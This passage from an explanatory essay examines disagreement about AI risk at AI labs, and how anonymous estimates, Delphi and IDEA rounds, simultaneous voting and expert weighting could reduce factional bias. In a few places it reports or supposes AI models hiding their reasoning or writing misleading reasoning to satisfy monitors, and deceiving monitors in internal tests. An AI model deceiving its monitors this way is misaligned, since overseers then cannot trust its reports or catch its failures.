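The statement's wording helps explain how such people could agree. The signers accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. People who expect catastrophe can sign because of the first two accusations, while those who think the danger is exaggerated can sign because they object to the lobbying and see Anthropic's warnings as an attempt to gain power. The statement contains no estimate of risk, so the signatures are not evidence that the two camps' judgments have converged.

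It also described all of a company's staff the same way, although Hubinger and Marks had publicly expressed the fear that motivated many of the signers. Like the biologists' rival statements of 2014, it gave people no way to endorse only part of it.

### Doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy monitors. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety or no longer understood how serious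 the risks were.

OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, because the company itself uses it, a point that would be hard to predict from either the "safety" or the "speed" label. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen unnamed sources can establish that a debate exists, but not how many people are on each side. If the two companies had 10,000 staff between them, 25 people would be 0.25% of the total, and most of the rest might agree or disagree with them. People who call a journalist are also likely to be more worried than those who don't. Wright's article, published the same day, adds background but relies on Mills's interviews, so it is not independent confirmation.

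Mills's sources also seem to contradict Marks, who said that concern rises with seniority. Marks may have meant senior researchers, while Mills's sources meant executives. Or the executives may be as frightened as their staff but less willing to show it. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers spoke more mildly in the press than in private.

### Whether two camps still describe the dispute

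By autumn 2026, lab leaders were voicing many of the fears once associated with "doomers". Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Amodei wrote an essay calling for the industry to pace itself, and more than 1,000 people backed a petition on "pacing the frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic kept training more powerful models. President Trump called the talk of a slowdown a "HOAX", according to Wright.

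Neither "doomer" nor "accelerationist", in the usual sense, describes an executive who thinks AI could be catastrophic and is building it as fast as a competitor. The remaining disputes are about whether one company should stop if the others don't, whether to stop training new models or only withhold them from release, and whether executives will keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive. Estimates of the danger matter in all of these disputes, but two people with the same estimate can still disagree.

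The usual camps also leave out people who doubt that superintelligence is the right thing to argue about. Someone can expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and still think that the pace of social change will depend more on people and organizations, which change slowly. They might take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence, and mainly want better institutions and a more resilient society. This person might sound like an accelerationist when talking about progress and like a safety person when talking about institutions.

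The old labels could still do harm after they stop being accurate. A manager who has known somebody as "the doomer" since 2023 may keep discounting that person's warnings even after the chief executive starts giving similar ones.

### What surveys suggest instead

People may judge AI risk differently because they have different ideas of what AI is, rather than because of factional labels. Field found two clusters of belief among the experts who answered, about 10% of those invited. One was that AI is a controllable tool that people could switch off if it misbehaved, and the other was that it is a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop drives such as self-preservation. Beliefs within each cluster were correlated, but Field counted any correlation of 0.25 or more as a link. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, so many respondents must have held beliefs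 from both clusters.

The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AI that beats the best scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

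The groups differ most over how the technology will behave. Industry staff disagreed slightly more strongly than the safety researchers with the claim that safety work wastes time, which is the question closest to the supposed quarrel between safety and speed. These numbers are fragile, though. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. If so, one person changing an answer from 1 to 5 would shift the average by 0.57.

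Unfamiliarity is another rival explanation. Field found that 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with some practical machine learning, so each side may lack knowledge that the other has. But the survey predates the models of 2026. At the time, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far off to worry about. Fewer would presumably agree now that an unreleased version of Claude has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

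Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" was also less unusual than the reaction to it suggested. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Most of those researchers did not work at leading labs, and the question had no ten-year limit, but estimates that high were not confined to a small camp.

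### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and later revised, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out what AI experts disagree about. They used language models to extract the premises from what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of Fridman's podcast and sort them into types, such as claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes and values. They then used the models to compare optimists with pessimists and look for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were settled.

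For existential risk, they had 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Of the 9,182 pairs they compared, 82% contradicted each other.

| Type of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists at opposite ends of the debate, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capable AI to arrive gradually, so that safety measures can keep pace, and thinks many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover. Someone who accepts LeCun's premises should give a low estimate of the risk of extinction, and someone who accepts Yampolskiy's should give a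 high one, even if neither person is loyal to a faction.

Koçak and colleagues' count includes values that people left unstated. They had the models infer missing premises, and 42.5% of the value premises they counted were inferred. They also cite a separate project in which sceptical and concerned forecasters worked together for months and still disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. The pattern varied by subject. Arguments about AI and jobs depended mostly on forecasts, while values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, although that sample was too small to be sure.

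Two of the three language models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are themselves involved in the debate, though it is not obvious which way that would bias the sorting. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they did not check the later classification of disagreements.

The study counts against the idea that the camps simply want different things. It provides much less evidence about whether the camps distort their members' judgment, because a podcast speaker whose camp had shaped their judgment would still defend it with claims about causes. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, but they warn that disagreements about forecasts could become conflicts of identity.

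### The three tests inside a lab

As far as the public record shows, no AI lab has tested for distortion by giving its staff the same safety analysis under different teams' names, comparing their open and anonymous estimates of a risk, or scoring rival factions' forecasts against what happened.

Some testimony bears on how public and private estimates compare. Coxon's remark about executives describes label avoidance, or something close to it. Soares, writing as So8res (2026), makes a similar complaint about Amodei in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He says that when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had mainly meant Anthropic. Soares had signed the statement against the company and is not a neutral judge of its chief executive's manner. An executive about to sell shares to the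 public may also avoid such a question more because lawyers worry about liability than because of the word "doomer".

The wish to avoid the label may still be real. Coxon called the word "doom" kind of silly but kept the estimate, and he pointed out that serious leaders in the industry were on record about the possibility of human extinction.

Scoring the factions on their forecasts of extinction would reveal little, because even ten years without a catastrophe would favour a 1% estimate for that period over a 10% estimate by only 1.1 to 1. Forecasts of incidents like the break-ins of summer 2026 would have been more useful. If each faction had written down beforehand how likely it thought such an incident was, the labs would now have some evidence about which faction judged better. If anyone did record such forecasts, the companies have not released them.

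### Money, secrecy and access

Without those tests, other explanations for what people at the labs say are at least as good. Financial incentives can lead people to overstate or understate risk. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its share sale, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so many of its employees had a reason not to frighten investors. Critics see the opposite incentive, since a frightening product sounds valuable and may attract regulation that only large companies can afford. Because financial incentives could explain both loud warnings and silence, they don't predict much, but they do make both unreliable signs of what somebody believes.

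Unequal access to information explains more of the disagreement. VandeHei and Allen admit that the insiders' warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise", but think it would be reckless to ignore people who can see unreleased models. Suppose an employee and an outside expert both put the chance of losing control of an AI system at 5%. The employee then sees an internal test in which a model deceives its monitors, and judges this result four times as likely if the danger is real than if it is not. The employee's estimate should rise to about 17%. The outsider, who has heard only that somebody at a lab is worried, may stay near 5% and wonder whether the employee has joined the doomers. Both have reasoned properly, but their estimates differ because the lab kept the test result secret.

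The same could happen within a company if only some teams can use the newest model or read its test results. Access might also explain Marks's remark about seniority, since senior staff probably see more. Selection is another possible explanation, because many of the people who have been at Anthropic longest joined when it was a small company founded by people worried about AI.

The most important factions may now be the companies themselves. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. Predicting how reckless a competitor will be is also a risk judgment, and employees make it without seeing the competitor's internal tests. If people at two rival companies overestimate each other's recklessness, both companies have a reason to keep racing. Seeing each other's test results might weaken that reason.

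## Collecting estimates before people take sides

An AI lab can control what its staff see when they estimate a risk, even if it can't easily change what they think of one another. It can hide the names on other people's estimates, ask for answers before anyone has spoken, or have committee members vote at the same time. Researchers have tested each of these procedures, though mostly on topics other than AI and with people who did not belong to rival factions at work.

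### A climate forecast with and without party labels

*Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018) is the most direct test of hiding labels. The researchers recruited 2,400 people online, half conservative and half liberal, and asked them to forecast the extent of Arctic sea ice in 2025 from a NASA graph. The ice had been shrinking for decades, but the graph ended with a rise, which some people took for a new trend. The researchers counted a forecast as having the right trend if it was below the last point on the graph.

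Everyone answered three times. Control participants worked alone. The others belonged to networks of 20 conservatives and 20 liberals, and saw the average answer of four people in their network before revising their own. In some networks, participants saw only this average. In others, they also saw the logos of the Democratic and Republican parties, or the ideology of each of the four people.

At first, nearly 40% of the conservatives and 26% of the liberals misread the trend, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site. After they exchanged answers without labels, 88% of the conservatives and 86% of the liberals read it correctly. Among people who worked alone, the share who were right rose only about 3 points for conservatives and 5 for liberals. Centola said the improvement disappeared when the bottom of the screen showed a picture of the two party symbols.

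The symbols carried no information about sea ice, so the effect seems to come mostly from reminding people of their camps. But the result depends on the measure of accuracy. Guilbeault and colleagues also calculated how much the average error fell, in millions of square kilometres.

| What participants saw | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| No answers from others | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Average answer only | 0.57 | 0.26 |
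| Average answer and party logos | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Average answer and each person's ideology | 0.57 | 0.58 |

By this measure, conservatives improved just as much with labels as without them, and liberals improved more with labels. One unusual group pulled down the liberals' figure without labels, but the median was still only 0.35. Guilbeault and colleagues emphasize that conservatives who saw no labels improved significantly more than those who worked alone, while conservatives who saw labels did not. But the figures for the two label conditions were 0.57 and 0.56, so this difference in significance is very weak evidence that labels affected the size of people's errors. Labels may mainly have kept some people from switching between predicting more ice and predicting less.

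The researchers also ran the versions one after another over a year, so something else might have changed between them. A smaller experiment with 677 people avoided this problem by running both versions at the same time. Participants saw answers from four computer-controlled players, with or without political labels. Without labels, significantly more conservatives switched to the correct trend than switched away from it, but with labels the difference was not significant. Liberals improved either way. Both experiments used a single question, and the researchers found no lasting effect on anyone's beliefs about climate change.

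### When like-minded groups improve

If factions first discuss a question separately, group polarization may push their estimates apart before they share them. But Becker, Porter and Centola found in 2019 that like-minded groups can also become more accurate. They put Democrats and Republicans in separate groups and asked them factual questions with a political slant, such as how much unemployment had changed under President Obama. Participants saw other members' answers and could revise their own. Individual answers became 35% more accurate, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019). The two parties' answers also moved closer together, although the parties had no contact.

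These participants exchanged only numbers, so nobody heard one-sided arguments. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) notes that they also earned money for accurate answers. A product manager may instead earn a bonus for shipping on time. On the sea ice question, 71% of participants in five all-conservative networks without labels ended with the right trend, compared with 88% of the conservatives in mixed networks.

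Seeing other people's answers improves a group's average if the people furthest from the truth change their answers the most. Suppose three engineers estimate how many security incidents a company had last year. They say 12, 14 and 40, an average of 22, and the true number is 10. If only the engineer who said 40 is unsure, and moves halfway toward the average of the other two, the group's average falls to 17.5. If that engineer instead keeps the estimate of 40, and the other two each move halfway toward the average of their colleagues, the group's average rises to 26.5.

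*How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks* (2022) proves a more general version of this. Exchanging estimates improves a group's accuracy when the more accurate members have more influence, and reduces it when they have less. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether people should see one another's estimates, a disagreement noted in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. Becker (2018) argues in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that exchange helps when everyone has the same number of connections. If a few people have most of the influence, as in a meeting where everyone waits for the chief scientist to speak, the group will be about as accurate as those people are.

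### Private estimates and Delphi rounds

The simplest precaution is to have everyone write down an estimate before the meeting, so that members of a release committee can't copy the first speaker. In Sunstein's example of the waste dumps, B and C would already have recorded their doubts, so the chain of false agreement couldn't start. The committee also needs these estimates if it wants to know whether discussion changed its members' minds.

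Collecting estimates privately doesn't remove mistakes that people share. If three safety engineers have all read the same alarming report and missed its correction, averaging their answers will not cancel the error.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, adds more rounds. A facilitator collects estimates and reasons, sends everyone a summary without names, and asks them to answer again, usually two or three times. In a lab split into factions, an engineer could read the argument that monitoring goes offline during updates without knowing that it came from "the doomer". The 2015 review *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* lists lower social pressure as one of the method's main strengths compared with other group methods.

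In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi's accuracy. Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of individual estimates in twelve studies and worse in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures, so much of the benefit may come from having any fixed procedure.

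The Delphi method hides who holds a view but still shows which view is common. If six people answer 0.1% and four answer 20%, the median is 0.1%, and the four will learn that they are in the minority. Some may then lower their estimates for that reason alone. A facilitator can reduce this pressure by showing every estimate with its reasons instead of a single median.

### Investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate

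The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a newer version of Delphi that includes open discussion. People study the question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers without names, discuss the reasons, and privately answer again. The organizers combine the second set of answers mathematically.

A participant estimating a quantity gives a low figure, a high figure and a best guess. In one version, the participant also says how likely the true value is to fall between the low and high figures. A cautious expert can therefore express doubt without changing the best guess. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for researchers who run trials of treatments for rare diseases, recommends removing names from the charts of first answers so that seniority and reputation don't affect how people read the answers.

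The discussion is meant to share information and clear up differences in wording, such as the two imaginary teams' different definitions of a "serious incident", not to produce agreement. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants used IDEA to rank emerging issues. To limit peer pressure, they scored the issues anonymously in both rounds and did not seek consensus. This should weaken social comparison, because nobody has to defend a final number in front of teammates. It does little about one-sided arguments if the group is all safety staff, so the organizers have to invite people who know different things.

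Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the procedure on questions about natural resources. The combined judgments were almost always better than those of individuals, and the second round improved both individual and group answers. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* cites evidence that groups using IDEA can predict which research findings will replicate. These results don't show whether IDEA helps when participants regard one another as opponents.

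### Voting at the same time

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a similar change to its advisory committees, the panels of outside experts that it consults on difficult decisions about drugs and medical devices. Members used to announce and explain their votes one after another. From 1 August 2007 they voted at the same time, usually with electronic buttons, and gave their names and reasons only after the count. The FDA wanted to stop later voters from following earlier ones.

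*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used the change to estimate how often this had happened. In its model, about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and they did so in about 9% of the votes cast in sequence. Temporary members were more likely than regular members to follow others.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, by Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou, compares 563 meetings from before and after the change. The share of questions decided unanimously fell from 45% to 26%. With controls for differences between committees, products and questions, it fell from about 45% to 32%.

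The researchers think most of this fall in unanimity came from better discussion. Members who all vote at the same moment can't rely on hearing colleagues explain their votes first, so they need to ask questions beforehand. The transcripts fit this explanation. The share of questions that speakers put to a named committee member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and speaking time became more equal. Chan and Markou also used software that places words with similar meanings close together, and found that discussions covered a slightly wider range of subjects, which accounted for about half of the fall. But a committee assessing a harder drug would probably discuss more subjects and disagree more, whatever the voting rule.

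The committees' recommendations may also have improved.

| Later problem with a drug the committee had recommended | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Received its first boxed warning after approval | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Had an existing boxed warning strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

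Committees recommended about 72% of drugs after the change to simultaneous voting, compared with 67% before, so they had not simply become stricter. The fall in new boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious safety warnings, was statistically significant even after the researchers allowed for the shorter time that newer drugs had been on sale. Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* quotes Chan saying, on the basis of drug withdrawals, that simultaneous decisions are "more than twice as effective", which is too strong because there were only eleven withdrawals and the difference was not statistically significant.

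Every committee changed its rule on the same day, so no comparison group kept the old one. The FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in those years. Chan and Markou tried to account for this, and they found similar results on voting and discussion when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change. They still can't rule out other causes.

Simultaneous voting also doesn't change the order in which people speak. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined a panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more likely to vote in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted at once. Early speakers may have shaped the majority's view before the vote. A release committee that adopted simultaneous voting but always let the head of product speak first could have the same problem, which is a reason to collect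 private estimates as well.

### Weighting experts by their record

The procedures described so far give everyone's final answer equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, often called the Classical Model, that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organizer knows but they don't. For each question, an expert gives three figures: a low one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

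An expert whose figures mean what they are supposed to mean will, over many questions, find 5% of the true values below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. Cooke's calibration score measures how well an expert's results fit this pattern:

calibration = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2N × Σ s ln(s ÷ p)

Here N is the number of questions, p is the expected share in each of the four ranges (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), s is the share the expert actually got, and Σ means adding up the four results. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. An expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, because anyone can be right by saying that a number is between zero and a billion. The two scores give the weight:

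weight = calibration × information, or 0 if calibration is below a chosen cutoff

Suppose two engineers answer ten test questions. The first engineer's four ranges contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. The second engineer gives much narrower ranges, and the counts are 2, 3, 2 and 3. Half of the true values are therefore outside the range that should have contained nine in ten, and the calibration score is 0.014. Even if the second engineer's information score is twice as high, the first engineer gets about 30 times as much weight. The weights don't depend on either engineer's team or reputation, which makes the method attractive for an organization with factions.

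In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke checked the method on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights with about 80% of each study's test questions and used the rest to test them. On a score that combined calibration and information, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights were somewhat better calibrated on the questions held back. Cooke was checking his own method, and an earlier check by Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage on new questions.

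Weighting people's estimates by their scores on test questions is weakest for harms that have never happened. A lab could test its staff on how many attacks got past a safeguard last month, but nobody knows whether people who do well on such questions are also better at estimating the chance of human extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with long-run estimates of catastrophe, so weighting by scores would probably not settle disagreements about extinction. Factions could also fight over the test questions, with the product team proposing questions about releases that went well and the safety team proposing questions about incidents.

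### Combining 20% and 0.1%

If the organization wants a single number, someone also has to decide how to combine the final answers. Two equally large camps might put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and 0.1%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study with a similar gap, in which a concerned group put the risk of extinction from AI at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%.

The ordinary average is (20% + 0.1%) ÷ 2, or about 10%. Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 for the first camp and 0.001 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.001, for the second:

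combined odds = √(0.25 × 0.001) ≈ 0.016

These odds correspond to a probability of about 1.6%. If the company stops any project with more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, it would stop this one using the average but let it go ahead using the geometric mean. The evidence and the estimates are the same in both cases, so whoever picked the rule has decided whether the project goes ahead.

Both rules can be justified. If a manager thinks that one camp is right but has no idea which, the chance of catastrophe is exactly the average of the two estimates. The geometric mean handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose both camps see a test result that is four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their estimates should rise to 50% and about 0.4%, which average 25%. If the company had averaged first and then adjusted its 10% for the same result, it would have got 31%. The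 geometric mean gives about 6% in either order.

The two rules also reward different kinds of exaggeration.

| The two camps' estimates | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.1% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 40% and 0.1% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 20% and 0.001% | 10% | 0.16% |

If a company averages the estimates, the worried camp can double the result by doubling its own estimate, while the sceptical camp can barely lower it. If the company uses the geometric mean, the sceptical camp can cut the result to a tenth by moving from 0.1% to 0.001%, or to zero by answering zero. The company should therefore choose its rule before anyone gives an estimate, and preferably keep the camps from tailoring their answers to it.

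Other rules for combining estimates can give a result outside the range of the originals. Lohn takes two experts with independent evidence who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent confidence that no catastrophe will occur, the combined figure falls to about 4%, because each expert adds a separate reason not to worry. If the remainder only means "I don't know", the combined figure rises to 32%. Lohn suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against one. Two camps might then find that they agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much the lack of evidence should reassure them.

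When estimates differ as widely as 20% and 0.1%, it is usually better to report both with their reasons, since a single number may match nobody's opinion. A manager who sees both can ask whether the decision depends on which camp is right. If a two-week delay is worthwhile even at 0.1%, the company can delay without settling the argument. If it is worthwhile only at 20%, the manager knows to investigate why the estimates differ.

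Reporting one figure for each camp could make the camps seem more solid than they are. A chart of every anonymous estimate avoids this, because it shows people in the middle and doesn't require anyone to join a side.

### What anonymity costs

Anonymity is hard to keep in a team of six. If one unsigned estimate is 40% and its author mentions models that deceive their monitors, everyone will know who wrote it. The open discussion in IDEA reveals more about who holds which view. An outside facilitator can rewrite the reasons in neutral language and show only ranges, but this removes some of the detail that might have persuaded people in the group.

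Hiding names also hides expertise. If one of the six spent months testing the safeguard and the others read a summary, the others should probably give that person's estimate more weight, as the mathematical work on influence implies. The facilitator could note relevant experience beside an estimate, such as "ran the tests", without naming a team, but in a small group that may still identify the person.

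People may also take less care over an estimate that nobody can trace to them. The FDA's committees avoid this by publishing each member's vote after the count, which keeps members accountable while still letting them vote independently. This prevents copying but does little about label avoidance, because a member who fears being called an alarmist knows the vote will soon be public. A lab could instead let a facilitator keep the names and give each person their own accuracy scores once the outcomes are known. Staff would have to trust the facilitator not to show the list to their managers.

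## Procedures that make the camps argue productively

Private first estimates can show a release committee that its members disagree, but not why. The members still have to argue, and a badly run argument can leave the safety and product teams more convinced of what each already thought. Researchers have tested several ways to improve these arguments, from assigning one person to disagree to having people with opposing views on AI risk work together for eight weeks.

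### Assigning someone to disagree

In devil's advocacy, a member attacks the group's proposal, whether or not they believe the criticism. In dialectical inquiry, part of the group must also propose an alternative, which Cosier treats as the fundamental difference between the two methods. For example, a product team might want to release a model to every customer because the last three releases went well. A devil's advocate might object that the earlier models could not act on their own. Under dialectical inquiry, a second subgroup would assume that the new model will fail in new ways and draw up a rival plan, such as a two-month trial with ten customers. The group would then debate both plans' assumptions before choosing.

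In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus, using groups of business students. Both techniques led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision and keep working together, which might matter to factions that have to meet again.

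Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either technique did better than their average member, so the arguing seems to have helped. It may not have to damage goodwill, either. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a management simulation. Dialectical inquiry led to the best long-term planning, and its participants were the most satisfied.

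Studies disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found the clearest advantage for devil's advocacy over relying on an expert's recommendation. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe past research as favouring both techniques over relying on an expert. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, had warned that features of the experimental tasks might explain some of the earlier results. Much of this research also concerns business strategy, and a group that writes a better plan will not necessarily estimate a danger more accurately.

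Charlan Nemeth and colleagues raised a more serious doubt about devil's advocacy in 2001. They compared a real dissenter with people instructed to play devil's advocate. The real dissenter led others to think of more and better solutions. In a related experiment, listening to a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. One reason may be that a real dissenter risks the group's disapproval, which suggests conviction, while everyone knows the advocate will drop the criticism when the meeting ends.

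A laboratory with factions already has real dissenters, so it has less need to assign a devil's advocate. Assigning the role could still help a product manager who has doubts about a release but does not want a reputation as a doomer. It would help less if the same safety engineer played the part every time, since colleagues discount objections they expect.

### Mixed groups and moderators

In Vinokur and Burnstein's 1978 experiments, evenly matched sides moved sharply closer after discussion, which suggests that putting opponents in one room can reverse polarization. However, the participants were undergraduates with no history of departmental rivalry. Later experiments with ordinary citizens added moderators and briefing materials.

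Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) sorted about 200 Finns by their views on immigration and randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. The like-minded groups did not become more extreme, and people in the groups that opposed immigration became more accepting of it. Every group had a moderator, rules for discussion and a briefing, any of which might have prevented polarization.

Strandberg and colleagues tested part of that explanation in 2019 with like-minded groups discussing the position of the Swedish language in Finland. Groups that talked freely polarized, but groups with a moderator and rules did not. The experiment doesn't show whether the moderator or the rules would work alone.

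The best-known American example is "America in One Room", a deliberative poll held near Dallas in September 2019. Just over 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other national issues in moderated groups of mixed opinion. They also read balanced briefing materials and questioned experts. Democrats and Republicans moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States legally fell from about 79% to about 40%. A comparison group that answered the same questions but did not attend changed much less.

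| Study | What differed between participants | What the design cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Grönlund and colleagues | Mixed or like-minded group | Briefing, moderator and rules, which everyone had |
| Strandberg and colleagues | Free or moderated discussion | The moderator from the rules |
| America in One Room | Attending or staying at home | Briefing, moderators, mixed tables, experts and a weekend together |

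Mixing the sides therefore has the weakest support of these features, although organizations usually think of it first. A release committee already mixes safety and product staff. If its meetings go badly, a neutral chair and an agreed summary of the test results might help more than adding people from each side.

These events also measured opinions on policy, which can't be checked against a correct answer. Two teams that move from 30% and 10% to a shared 20% may have learned from each other or just averaged their estimates.

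### Belonging to one larger group

Another approach is to remind both factions that they belong to the same organization. Samuel Gaertner, John Dovidio and colleagues tested this idea in 1989 by forming small groups of students and bringing pairs of groups together. Some pairs learned to think of themselves as one larger group, while others kept their separate identities. Participants in the merged groups showed less bias, mainly because they liked the former outsiders more.

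Matthew Levendusky later found that reminding Americans of their national identity made them feel warmer toward the other party. One part of that study suggested that the Independence Day holiday had a similar effect, but an attempt to replicate that result failed.

Warmer feelings may make people listen, but these studies did not test whether people then judged risks more accurately. Their judgments might even become less accurate. Cruwys and colleagues found that people see less risk in members of their own group, so a safety engineer who comes to see the developers as "us" might check their work less carefully.

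The factions may also disagree about what the larger group stands for. Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel argue that each subgroup tends to treat its own qualities as typical of the whole. Even if everyone in a company agrees that it exists to build safe and useful AI, the safety team might think real members are careful while the product team thinks real members ship products.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

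Bowes and colleagues' adversarial collaboration on political rigidity could end with an experiment because they agreed on a measure and could collect the data. The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on a question that nobody can test by experiment, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition included human extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.

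Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the experiment in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, December 2025) and in a much longer earlier report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (March 2024). They recruited 11 "sceptics" from the institute's 2022 tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%; nine were superforecasters. Another 11 "concerned" participants, mostly safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, were expected to give estimates above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this second group.

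The two groups worked together in April and May 2023. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a private forum, and each had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, usually with a moderator. On these calls they summarized each other's views and then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

The two groups' estimates hardly converged. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so whether they moved toward the concerned group depends on which average one uses. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the attention that governments and the public had begun to give AI risk. GPT-4 had come out in March, and these three might have changed their minds without meeting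 a sceptic.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their accounts of the other side's case mostly matched what that side had written. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted theories without evidence. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought progress was fast and control of AI an unsolved problem.

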